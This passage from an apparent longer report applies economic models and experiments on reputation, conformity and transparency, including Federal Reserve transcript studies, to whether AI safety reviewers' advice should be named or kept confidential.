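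An expert's effort depends on how much one new piece of work can change observers' opinion of her. In a version of Holmström's model with a single future period, the new work's weight in that opinion is h/(H + h), where H measures how much observers already know about her and h measures how clearly they see the new work. For a newcomer with H = 4 and h = 1, the weight is 20 percent. If a detailed record doubles h to 2, the weight rises to 33 percent. For a veteran with H = 16, the same record raises it only from 6 to 11 percent. Records should therefore motivate newcomers most. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

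An expert adviser's main effort is gathering and studying evidence before the meeting. A reviewer who expects someone to read the record later might go through the raw test transcripts instead of skimming a summary. But this depends on the reader being able to tell who did the work. Readers can learn little about any one member's preparation from minutes that report only a panel's joint conclusion, so most of this added care probably depends on naming individual members.

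There are exceptions even in theory. Prat cites other economists' examples in which people work harder when the boss sees only a rough measure of their performance than when he sees the performance itself.

### Why people agree more when others are watching

Suppose everyone thinks beforehand that an AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a reviewer's clues are right 70 percent of the time. If she sees a sign of danger, the chance rises to about 21 percent, and an executive would want to know that it has doubled. But if people will later judge her by whether she was right, she still does better to say "safe", because that answer will be correct almost four times in five.

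Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *Reputational cheap talk* that, in this yes-or-no case, the expert reports honestly if and only if the initial probability lies between (1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2, where t is her expected ability on a scale from 0 to 1. A reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time has t = 0.4, so she is honest when the initial probability is between 30 and 70 percent. Most people would put the chance of a catastrophe from any particular model far below 30 percent. The conformity effect could therefore be worst for the rare and severe dangers that safety review is meant to catch.

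Asking an expert for a number instead of a verdict helps less than one might hope. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that an expert who wants to look accurate cannot be fully honest in equilibrium, except in a few special cases. In their main examples, she moves her report towards what people already expect, because an extreme forecast looks as if it were based on poor information. Her report still conveys some of what she knows, but not all of it.

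The loss grows when several reviewers do this. Suppose three reviewers each start from a 10 percent chance of danger and see an independent sign of it. If a manager questions them separately, all three say "safe". If they first pool their signs, the chance of danger comes to about 59 percent, and they can all say "dangerous" without risking their reputations. Consistent with this, *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2019) found that letting experts exchange information before they advise improves the advice when people already have a firm expectation, and makes it worse when they are very uncertain.

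Speaking in turn causes a different problem, which Scharfstein and Stein (1990) described in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. A manager who sees a colleague's choice may copy it and ignore substantial information of her own. If both are wrong, the mistake looks like bad luck, whereas a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent. Scharfstein and Stein thought this copying would occur only if able managers tended to make similar mistakes. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it generally occurs without that assumption.

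A panel can illustrate their point. Everyone starts out 60 percent sure that a system is safe, and each reviewer's clue is again right 70 percent of the time. The first reviewer has seen nothing worrying and says "safe", which raises the group's confidence to 78 percent. The second has seen a danger sign, which lowers her own estimate to 60 percent, but she also says "safe" because it is still more likely to be right. The third knows that she would have said "safe" whatever she had seen, so he learns nothing from her and says "safe" whatever he has seen himself. The minutes of a ten-person panel could therefore accurately record a unanimous approval that rests on one person's clue.

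### Seeing the advice and seeing the result

Prat distinguishes transparency about an expert's action from transparency about its consequences. He argues that letting observers see the consequences helps, while letting them see the action can do harm.

His main example translates easily into safety review. Half of all testers are skilled. A skilled tester always notices a real danger, but when a system is harmless, her impression is no better than a coin toss. An unskilled tester's impression is always a coin toss. Half of the systems are dangerous. Suppose first that observers see both the tester's call and the truth, and expect her to report her honest impression. This is how likely they would think it that she is skilled:

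| Her call | The system is dangerous | The system is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Safe" | 0 | 1/2 |

Calling a system dangerous never makes a tester look worse and sometimes makes her look better. Every tester therefore does it, whatever she noticed, so the calls are worthless and right only half the time. If observers see only whether she was right, her best strategy is to follow her impression, which is right 5/8 of the time, and observers also learn something about her skill.

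In this case conformity produced false alarms. Prat's expert acts as people expect an able expert to act, so the direction of the error depends on what people see as a sign of ability. If skilled testers were known for recognising when an odd result was harmless, all testers would offer reassurance. Named advice might therefore produce too many warnings at a company that admires people who find dangerous behaviour, and too few at one that admires calm judgement.

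The harm also arises only if one answer is a much better sign of skill than the other. If skilled testers mistook harmless systems for dangerous ones at most a quarter of the time, instead of half, honest calls would again be possible. Observers could then see every call without distorting it and would learn more about which testers were skilled.

Prat points out that once the expert has acted, the decision maker always gains by finding out what she did, even if he promised secrecy. He gains most in the cases where secrecy was most worth promising. This gives advisers a further reason to distrust sealed minutes when one executive controls access to them.

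Prat's expert also makes the decision herself, so observers can judge her by the outcome. To judge a safety adviser, who does not make the decision, they also need to know what she advised. Hiding the advice and revealing the outcome would work for an adviser only if some trusted person compared the two and told others how often she was right.

Observers can safely see more of an expert's action when they learn the result more often, because only fear of failure discourages her from conforming. Prat concludes that nobody should reveal an action before its consequences are known. He notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom-of-information law, releases working papers on a decision only after officials have carried it out. The same reasoning supports delaying the release of safety advice.

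For AI systems, though, the result may never come. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out whether releasing it would have done harm. Even when a system is released, a year without disaster doesn't show that an adviser who put the risk at 2 percent was wrong. Without a result, an executive may judge the advice by comparing it with his own impression. Prat describes a model by Canice Prendergast in which an adviser foresees this, guesses what the boss thinks, and slants her report towards that view.

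Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that knowing the results can also leave the decision maker worse off when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, because an expert judged by results becomes more likely to choose whatever is most probably correct. For the reviewer who sees a 21 percent chance of danger, "safe" is the answer most likely to be right, but an executive who thinks a dangerous release is ten times as bad as a needless delay should wait.

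### Experts who know how good they are

The discussion so far has assumed that the expert doesn't know her own ability. If she does, she may exaggerate instead of conforming. Suppose two reviewers think a danger is 10 percent likely, and then both see the same alarming test result. One knows that she reads such tests well and raises her estimate to 40 percent. The other knows that she reads them badly and should raise hers only to 15 percent. Reporting 15 percent would reveal her weakness, so she is tempted to report 40 percent too.

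In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, experts who know their own ability exaggerate when the evaluator expects an honest statement of what they believe. When the evaluator expects an honest report of the clue, they still play it down, though abler experts do so less. The wording of a review form could therefore matter. "How likely is serious harm?" may lead experts who want to seem sure of themselves to overstate their views, while "What did you see?" may lead experts to understate what they saw.

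Hansen and colleagues conclude from the research that transparency amplifies whichever tendency people already have. People who are unsure of their ability conform more when others can see them, and people who know their ability become more contrarian. Both effects should be weaker for experienced people, whose reputations are already settled. Hansen and colleagues used this prediction to test for the effects in the Federal Reserve's transcripts. They also cite a study in which inexperienced stock analysts strayed less from the consensus forecast than experienced ones.

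This makes the theory hard to apply to AI safety, where few people have a long record of forecasts with known outcomes. A virologist may know how good she is at judging biological risks but have little idea how well she judges whether a model is deceiving its testers. In the same meeting, she might exaggerate on biological risks and conform on deception.

Executives also care about their reputations. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, found that decision makers who want to look able contradict other people's recommendations too often. Some decide alone even though advice is freely available, and advisers who expect to be contradicted distort what they say. Putting the advice on record could make these problems worse if executives get little credit for following a recommendation that everyone can read.

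*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026) gives a more favourable account of bold claims. In its model, a judge listens to someone who may be an expert or a quack. A bias towards extremism helps keep the real expert truthful, while the quack imitates her and sometimes panders to what the judge already believes. Judges with better information of their own are more likely to tell the two apart, so an external reviewer who has seen the test data might learn more from signed advice than the public could.

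### Committees that close ranks

Committee members also have to consider each other's reputations. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models two members who don't know their own competence, share their views and then vote on a project. The public sees the decision but never learns whether it was right. In the model, competent members always see the truth, so any disagreement proves that at least one member is incompetent. After the decision, both members, including the one who lost the argument, want to hide that they disagreed.

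Committee members' concern for their reputations can also distort the decision. Suppose each member has a 50 percent chance of being competent, and the committee adopts the project only if both consider it good. When it does, the public knows that they agreed and raises its estimate of each member's competence to 60 percent. When it doesn't, they may have disagreed, and the estimate falls to about 45 percent. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes approve a project that they should reject. If a company released a model only when both of its reviewers considered it safe, the reviewers would have the same incentive to approve it, because the public would see a refusal as a sign that they may have disagreed.

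Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. When votes are secret and outsiders see only the result, her committee members tend to vote for the outcome the voting rule already favors. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often than they otherwise would. This effect disappears when individual votes are public, though secret votes with the right voting rule can still produce better decisions than open ones. According to Hansen and colleagues, Levy's members know how able they are, whereas Visser and Swank's do not. A company is unlikely to know which assumption fits its own panel, so it can't rely on either model to predict which way secrecy will shift a vote.

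Recording a discussion adds a penalty for changing one's mind. Fehrler and Hughes (2015), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, model a committee of two members who each know their own ability. Members of high ability are always right, and the others are right more often than not. If outsiders see only the decision, the members tell each other honestly what they think and how sure they are. If outsiders also see the discussion, nobody admits to being unsure. A member of low ability also sticks to her first opinion after hearing a better one, because switching would reveal her low ability. Their laboratory experiment largely confirmed these predictions.

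In this model, recorded discussion leads to more wrong decisions in total. Any change from the status quo needs both members' votes, and members who hide what they know find it harder to agree, so they miss more good changes but make fewer bad ones. Someone who greatly fears a bad change may therefore prefer recorded discussion, even though it pools less information. If the status quo is to keep an AI system unreleased, full records could make dangerous releases rarer by making all releases harder.

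Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that committee members who must publish verbatim transcripts will meet privately first and then present a united front at the official meeting. Requiring transcripts might therefore produce a complete record of a staged meeting. The original discussion would be as private as before, and nobody would have chosen who should take part in it.

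Keeping advice from the public does not remove pressure from colleagues. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, study committees that never learn whether they were right, where a member's reputation among fellow members becomes important. Visser and Swank's older paper gives the example of President Kennedy's advisers, who in 1961 discussed a secret plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Several had serious doubts. Arthur Schlesinger later admitted that he had hesitated to object because others might think it presumptuous for a college professor to argue with the heads of major government institutions.

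### An illustration: when does an adviser warn?

A small invented example can combine the adviser's fears with her hope of changing the decision. It is simpler than the models above because it treats the harms to her reputation as fixed numbers instead of deriving them from what observers believe.

An adviser thinks a hazard is real with probability p. Giving a warning takes effort e. A warning changes the decision with probability d, and averting the harm is worth V to her. If she is named and the alarm proves false, she pays a cost c. If the hazard is real and the record shows that she kept silent, she pays a cost b. She warns if

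p × dV − (1 − p) × c − e > −p × b

or, rearranged, if

p > (e + c) / (dV + b + c).

The right-hand side is her threshold, the probability above which she speaks up. Let e = 0.1 and V = 10.

| Arrangement | c | b | d | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the record | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Named; only false alarms count against her | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Named; silence about a real hazard counts too | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
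| Off the record, and easier to ignore | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first two rows illustrate the usual argument for privacy. Naming the adviser raises her threshold for speaking up from 5 to 37 percent, so she keeps quiet about a one-in-four chance of danger that she would have mentioned in private. The third row shows that also using the record to hold her responsible for silence can undo much of this damage.

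If a company's file contains only warnings, advisers face a cost for false alarms but none for silence, because nobody can tell whether an adviser who isn't in the file had no concerns, had some but kept them to herself, or was never asked. To create the cost for silence, b, the company would have to ask every adviser and record "no concerns" as carefully as a warning.

The ranking reverses in the last row, where executives find unrecorded advice easier to ignore and it changes the decision only 5 percent of the time. The adviser then has less reason to warn off the record. She now warns at 20 percent off the record and 16 percent on it. With these numbers, named advice does better whenever b is above 2.5. The ranking therefore depends on the decision maker's behaviour as well as the adviser's fear. OpenAI's well-being council objected unanimously to adult mode in private, and the company's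 plans did not visibly change for about two months. Advisers who notice this may conclude that d is small.

The value of d could also depend on how often warnings are right. An adviser who speaks up at 5 percent will raise many false alarms, and executives may stop listening. One who puts her name to a warning only at 37 percent or above will be right more often. If executives noticed and acted on half of her warnings, her threshold would fall to 18 percent even with no penalty for silence.

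A low threshold isn't always best, either. The formula includes V, the value to the adviser of averting the harm, but not how much a needless delay hurts the company and its users. A decision maker who can check alarms easily should want to hear about a 5 percent chance of harm, but one who has to halt a release for every alarm might not.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models cover little besides reputation. Prat deliberately leaves out the harm a third party could do with revealed information, and in AI safety that harm can be the main reason for secrecy.

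The models also capture loyalty only in part. An adviser may stay quiet to spare a colleague whose work she would have to criticise, and the formula has no term for that colleague. She may also care enough about the people who would be hurt to give a warning that damages her career, and V can represent that concern.

A written warning can hurt a company in court even when it is correct. Suppose the adviser's employer therefore imposes an extra penalty of 1 on her for any written warning. In the third row of the table, her threshold would rise from 16 to 30 percent. Better protection from blame for false alarms would not remove this penalty.

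The illustration also covers only one warning, whereas advisers and executives may deal with each other for years. Prat cites a 1999 paper by Christopher Avery and Margaret Meyer, which found that keeping a record of a possibly biased adviser's recommendations can make her behave worse without revealing more about her. Long relationships can also protect confidential advice, because an executive who misreports what he heard in private may hear less next time, and an adviser who leaks may not be invited back. These consequences do little to deter either of them when a panel meets only once.

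## Laboratory experiments on secrecy and accountability

Predictions about named and unnamed advice are hard to test on real panels because outsiders rarely know what each member privately believed. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls what information each adviser receives and knows the right answer. The drawback is that the advisers are usually students, the question may be about coloured balls, and a good reputation earns them only a few francs.

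### Two voters and an observer

Fehrler and Hughes used a model to predict that committee members would share what they know when meeting in private and hide their uncertainty when watched. They tested this on 132 students in Zurich in 2013. In each of 20 rounds, the students formed groups of two voters and an observer. A computer chose a blue or a red jar with equal probability, and the voters had to decide which one it had chosen. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held the reverse.

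Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being "well-informed" and receiving a ball that always matched the jar. The others received a ball drawn from the jar, which matched it 55 percent of the time. Voters knew how good their own information was, but not their partner's. They showed each other a colour in a straw poll, chatted for about 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red if both voted for it, and otherwise chose blue, the status quo.

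The observer always learned the group's decision and the jar's true colour. In some sessions she also saw the individual votes, and in others she saw the votes and the whole discussion. She then estimated the probability that a voter was well-informed, earning up to 100 points for accuracy. The voter earned two points for each percentage point of her estimate. Voters earned nothing for a correct decision, so they could gain only by appearing well-informed. Four rounds counted for payment, at 0.15 Swiss francs a point, and participants took home 57 francs on average.

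Secrecy here meant secrecy from the observer, never between the two voters. She could not ignore their advice, because their vote was the decision. These were the error rates:

| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and individual votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

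An earlier draft by Fehrler and Hughes also gives the error rates that perfect pooling would have produced with the balls the students received. Groups with full privacy came within about one percentage point of that benchmark, while fully watched groups were nine points away. Given standard errors of 3.1 and 3.5 points, the overall gap between 27 and 33 percent could still be due to chance, but the differences for each colour are much less likely to be.

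Watched groups did worst when their members most needed to share information. In some groups, the jar was red, the well-informed voter held a red ball, and her poorly informed partner held a blue one. With full privacy, all of these groups chose correctly, but 45 percent chose wrongly when the observer could read the discussion.

One reason was that voters were less likely to admit how little they knew when they were observed. With full privacy, 92 percent told their partner how good their information was, and almost nobody lied. Under observation, only half told their partner, most of them claimed to be well-informed, and half of those claims were false. The other reason was that changing one's mind looked bad. In private, poorly informed voters who held a blue ball always gave way to a partner who claimed to know that the jar was red, but fewer than half did so when the observer had seen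 their first answer.

When only the votes were published, 19 percent of well-informed voters lied to their partner about their ball, although the model predicted this form of publication would be harmless. They lied in a straw poll that the observer could not see. The observer rated each voter mainly on that voter's own vote, so a well-informed voter lost nothing if the group got it wrong and could stand out if the partner voted wrongly. A safety panel that publishes named votes but keeps its discussion closed could create a milder version of this incentive. Real reviewers would probably not lie so blatantly, but one might withhold a useful doubt from a rival.

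Transparency helped observers recognise which voters were well-informed. Under secrecy, observers on average gave well-informed voters a 54 percent chance of being well-informed, and other voters 37 percent. Under full transparency, the figures were 61 and 29 percent. A company deciding whom to consult next time would want to know which advisers are well-informed, even if transparency made the first decision worse.

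### When the status quo is right

Full transparency nearly halved the errors when the jar was blue. Fehrler and Hughes ended the title of their 2014 version with "(And Why That May Be A Good Thing)", referring to this result. Later versions still include the result, but without that phrase.

The difference between private and observed votes comes mostly from pairs of poorly informed voters whose balls were different colours, which gave them no evidence favouring either jar. With full privacy, these pairs guessed, agreeing on red a little under half the time. Under observation, they more often voted for the colours of their own balls, so the vote split more often and blue won by default.

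The effect of transparency at an AI company depends on what happens when its reviewers disagree. If the laboratory rates carried over to a company that releases a model only when both reviewers agree to release it, full transparency would cut the share of dangerous models released from 28 to 16 percent but raise the share of safe models held back from 26 to 51 percent. If the company instead released on schedule unless both reviewers agreed to stop, the same rates would mean that full transparency cut the share of safe models delayed from 28 to 16 percent but raised the share of dangerous models released from 26 to 51 percent.

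If safe and dangerous models were equally common, full transparency would be worthwhile once wrongly departing from the default was about twice as bad as wrongly keeping to it. If only one model in ten were dangerous and the default were to hold a model back, transparency would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release were at least about 18 times as bad as a needless delay. Many people would accept that ratio for a catastrophe, so they should want open discussion when the default is to hold and private discussion when the default is to release. The GPT-4o update was closer to the second case, because its good test results favored release and the testers' doubts would have had to outweigh them.

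### Advice that decision makers could ignore

Most safety panels only advise. Fehrler and Hahn (2020) studied a similar arrangement in *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks*, separating the advisers from the people who decide. Each group had three experts and two decision makers, who both had to accept a project for it to go ahead. A bad project harmed everyone, while a good one helped one decision maker more than it hurt the other. Each decision maker had one expert who shared their interests, and the third expert was impartial. Each expert had a 50 percent chance of learning the truth about the project, and could reveal it or keep quiet but could not lie.

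Ninety students took part under each of three arrangements. In the first, the decision makers saw only the committee's recommendation. In the second, they also saw the evidence the experts had shared and how each had voted. The third was officially secret, but any expert could leak the evidence afterwards at a small cost to all three experts.

Experts shared evidence of a good project 68 percent of the time under secrecy, 52 percent under transparency and 53 percent when leaks were possible. The possibility of a leak reduced sharing about as much as full transparency did, and somebody leaked in almost half of those rounds. OpenAI's well-being council worked under something like the leak condition, since its views on adult mode reached the press after a private meeting.

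Experts shared warnings much more often. When they learned that a project would harm everyone, they said so about 90 percent of the time under all three arrangements. They held back evidence that would set the decision makers against each other. Openness may therefore do little to discourage experts from reporting a danger everyone would want to hear about, but more to discourage them from raising a doubt that would set the safety team against the product team.

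Naming the experts also made their joint advice easier to ignore. When decision makers didn't know the truth, they voted with a secret committee's recommendation 91 percent of the time if good projects were very valuable, and 77 percent if they were less valuable. Under transparency, the figures fell to 62 and 56 percent. Each decision maker followed the expert who shared his interests and disregarded the other two, although their votes were also informative. An executive who reads named advice could likewise pick the adviser he already agrees with. However, the experiment could not test whether a record would have shamed decision makers into heeding the advice, because nobody was watching them.

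Secrecy produced clearly better results for the group as a whole when good projects were very valuable, but the three arrangements did not differ significantly when good projects were less valuable.

### Confidence for show

Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested what happens when outsiders judge experts without learning whether the experts were right, as often happens in safety review. Their 282 participants in Rotterdam were either evaluators or members of two-person committees. Members did not know their own ability. They talked in private and made the decision on a risky project themselves, so once again nobody could ignore their advice. Evaluators saw the decision and, in some sessions, each member's statement of confidence in it. Some members earned only what the project earned, while others also earned money for good ratings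 from evaluators.

Paying members for their reputation did not distort the decisions, contrary to Visser and Swank's model, and members misreported their evidence to each other in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But it did make them present themselves as more confident. The share of "very confident" statements rose from 28 to 71 percent, and the share expressing doubt fell from 8 to 3 percent. Even so, the statements and the decision together carried about ten times as much information about members' ability as the decision alone. Readers of a signed safety review should therefore discount the reviewers' stated confidence but not ignore it.

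These members did much less damage than Fehrler and Hughes's voters, perhaps because they also earned money for good decisions, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Safety advisers usually care whether a model hurts people, so an experiment that rewards participants only for their reputation probably exaggerates the harm from openness.

Renes and Visser also describe three related experiments. Meloso and colleagues (2023) found that a lone adviser was more truthful when the answer was more uncertain beforehand, as theory predicts. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023) studied committee members who differed in ability and bias, and found that whether secrecy or transparency worked better depended on how ability and bias combined. Fehrler and Janas (2021) found that experts gathered more information when a decision maker consulted them one by one, but combined it better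 when consulted as a group.

In *The Swing Voter's Curse Revisited*, Bandyopadhyay, Deb and colleagues (2024) had voters acquire information of varying cost and quality. Groups did better when members knew what information their colleagues had acquired. A panel could share this knowledge among its members and still keep its discussion confidential from outsiders.

### Justifying the process or the result

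None of these committee experiments left much room for the discipline effect. Psychologists have tested it directly, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to someone and promising others anonymity. In most of these tests nobody acts on the judgements, so they cannot show whether advice would be ignored.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that it can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability most reliably produces careful, self-critical thought when people learn about it before they form an opinion. The audience should also be well-informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached a judgement than about the judgement itself. Above all, people should not know the audience's views.

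In an experiment reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), participants who knew their audience's politics shifted their stated views towards the audience's. Those who did not know considered more sides of the question. Those who had already committed themselves mostly looked for ways to defend their position. A safety reviewer who knows that the chief executive wants to launch is in a similar position to the first group, and one who gives an opinion and only then learns that it is on record is in a similar position to the third.

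Early experiments also suggested that it is better to judge people on their process than on their results. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) gave participants a marketing decision that had turned out badly and asked them to allocate more money. Those who expected to be assessed on their decision process put less into the failing product. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, however, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability produced better judgements only when participants could simply add up separate clues, not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Safety reviewers often face the second situation, since a capability may be dangerous only if a particular safeguard is weak.

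The largest test, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), found the opposite. It randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those judged on results were more accurate than those judged on process. The gap grew over time. But forecasters judged on process shared more useful knowledge, which helped people who read their explanations. Judging forecasters on both process and results gave some of each benefit.

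The forecasters' questions had answers within months, an advantage that AI safety reviewers often lack. Reviewers may be accountable only for their process when they judge the risk of a catastrophe, but a forecast of next month's test scores could be judged on both process and outcome.

### Anonymous estimates in rounds

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question separately. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons but without names, and the experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. This protects experts who fear looking foolish in front of colleagues, and the coordinator can still keep a full record of the advice.

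*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the true figure, so the trial showed that the estimates converged but not whether they were accurate.

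Later experiments tested Delphi on questions with known answers. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) counted the results. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and tied in 2. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and tied in 2. These counts don't measure the size of the gains, and the studies varied in how closely they followed the method.

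Graefe and Armstrong (2011) found a smaller advantage for Delphi in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*. Their 227 participants estimated ten factual percentages. Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight, and the methods did not differ significantly overall. Participants preferred talking in person.

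Most of these tests involved no decision maker who would use the answer, so they do not show whether decision makers take anonymous estimates less seriously. The majority can also still sway experts who answer anonymously, because each expert can see where most answers lie. If nine reviewers put the risk of a disaster at 1 percent and one puts it at 40 percent, the median is still 1 percent. The tenth reviewer's reasons need to reach the others and the decision maker along with the number.

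### Students and safety experts

Experiments with students can show whether an incentive changes what people reveal, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be among safety experts in a company. In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, a student earned three francs for ten extra percentage points in the observer's estimate, if the round counted. An employee who contradicts her chief executive may risk her job, and that fear could have a much larger effect on what she reveals. But she may also care about the people a model could harm, a concern that students making decisions about a jar did not have.

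Experience could make the problem worse. Under full transparency, the share of Fehrler and Hughes's voters who claimed to be poorly informed fell from 13 percent in the first ten rounds to 7 percent in the last ten. Fehrler and Hahn's experts also became less willing to reveal evidence for projects they favoured when decision makers could see it. Professionals have had years to learn how candour can hurt them, so they might behave more strategically than students.

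Real reviewers would find it harder to bluff than the voters in the experiment, who were anonymous strangers whose ability changed at random each round. Colleagues know which of them have run biological experiments, so the laboratory result applies best to new questions on which few people have a track record.

The most serious limitation is that the computer gave committee members their evidence without any effort on their part. Members who knew a record would show who had prepared could not respond by reading more transcripts or running another test. The experiments could therefore detect the conformity effect but not most of the discipline effect, which is the main benefit of keeping records, so they can't settle whether advice should be confidential or recorded. The accountability experiments do measure extra care, but mostly in people working alone, with no colleagues to impress and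 no executive to persuade.

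## Committees whose disclosure rules changed

Members of real committees, unlike laboratory volunteers, have weeks to prepare, and some have had the rules change while they were serving. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates learned that the public would eventually read its discussions almost word for word. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to end one-by-one voting on its expert panels.

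### The transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its 19 members are seven governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. All of them attend and speak at its eight meetings a year, but only 12 can vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over them but kept a typed transcript of each meeting in an archive.

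The archive of meeting transcripts became known because Congressman Henry B. Gonzalez, angry about the Federal Reserve's secrecy, was pressing it to be more open. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned Congress that if committee members' half-formed ideas became public, the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Most members learned about the transcripts in a conference call on 15 October 1993, though four had found out earlier. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to new ones. Hansen and colleagues treat the November 1993 meeting as the first at which members assumed the public would eventually read their words.

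The change created an unusually good natural experiment because many of the same people did the same job under the same chairman before and after it, and they had not chosen it. But the committee was never completely off the record, since the Federal Reserve already published minutes and votes. After the change, the public would also be able to read each member's own words, attributed by name.

### Fewer spoken objections

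Members of the Federal Open Market Committee often vote for a proposal they have just argued against, so formal votes are a poor measure of disagreement. Meade (2005) read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted who spoke against the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. She found much more disagreement in the discussion than in the votes. She points to a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40 percent in the justices' internal conference votes and 9 percent in their official decisions.

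Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, used these data to compare meetings before and after 1993. They found that members became less willing to dissent, both about the interest rate and about the "bias", the committee's signal of its likely next move. In a later column, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008), they suggested that publicity might have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate American policy.

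*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives the raw counts for voting members, excluding 1993. The figures for presidents here are the totals minus the figures for governors.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken dissents | 48 | 27 |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
| – by presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 |
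| – by presidents | 19 | 11 |
| Members who spoke against the proposal but voted for it | 27 | 16 |

Spoken dissent fell by 44 percent overall, by 71 percent among governors and by 29 percent among presidents. Tentative objections, which a member raises but drops when it is time to vote, seem to have declined at about the same rate as firm ones, although the numbers are small. The last row of the table shows that 56 percent of the members who objected aloud before 1993 voted for the proposal anyway, compared with 59 percent afterwards.

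Swank and colleagues also checked whether the committee had easier decisions to make after 1993, and it probably didn't. It changed interest rates ten times in the later period, compared with five in the earlier one, and seven of the ten changes were increases, some of them unpopular with the Clinton administration. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes. Greenspan may have become more dominant over these years, and President Clinton appointed new governors with more academic backgrounds.

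### Where the governors' arguments went

One explanation for the governors' sudden agreement is that they all worked in the same buildings, so they could argue before the official meeting and present a united front at it, even if they still disagreed. Greenspan had warned in 1993 that publicity would encourage such "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions".

Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described such discussions in a book that Swank and colleagues quote. At first Greenspan visited the governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. Later he did this the day before the meeting, at a regular gathering of the governors that the regional presidents did not attend. Meyer remembered the governors questioning each other at that gathering, whereas they delivered prepared speeches at the official meeting.

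Meyer's account is good evidence that frank discussion took place outside the transcribed meeting. It is weaker evidence that publication caused this, because he arrived more than two years after the change and could not compare the two periods. Greenspan may already have been visiting governors for years. Dissent fell most among the people who could most easily meet beforehand. That could mean either that debate moved out of the meeting or that governors became more cautious. The question cannot be settled from the transcripts, because they do not include conversations held before the meetings.

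### How newcomers and veterans reacted

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of publicity from everything else that happened in the 1990s. They compared how newcomers and veterans changed after 1993, because worries about reputation should affect newcomers most, whereas changes in the economy affect every member. They measured experience by years spent working in the Federal Reserve. Their main sample is the 19 people who were members in October 1993, followed for four years before and after that date.

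They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members took turns describing the economy, mostly from prepared material, and Greenspan spoke little, so preparation should matter most there. In the policy discussion, he opened with his preferred interest rate and the others had to respond, so the temptation to agree with him should be strongest there.

Some of their measures are counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. For the rest, they used an algorithm that sorted the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics, each a group of words that tend to occur together, such as words about inflation or trade. They then estimated the share of each member's speech that dealt with each topic. They picked out the topics that best predicted spoken dissent in Meade's data, and calculated how many of these a member covered, how closely her mix of topics matched the committee's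 average, and how likely someone with that mix was to agree with Greenspan.

The table gives their main results as percentages of the average before November 1993. The newcomer columns show how much more a member changed than a colleague with 20 more years of experience. "Unclear" means the estimate was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

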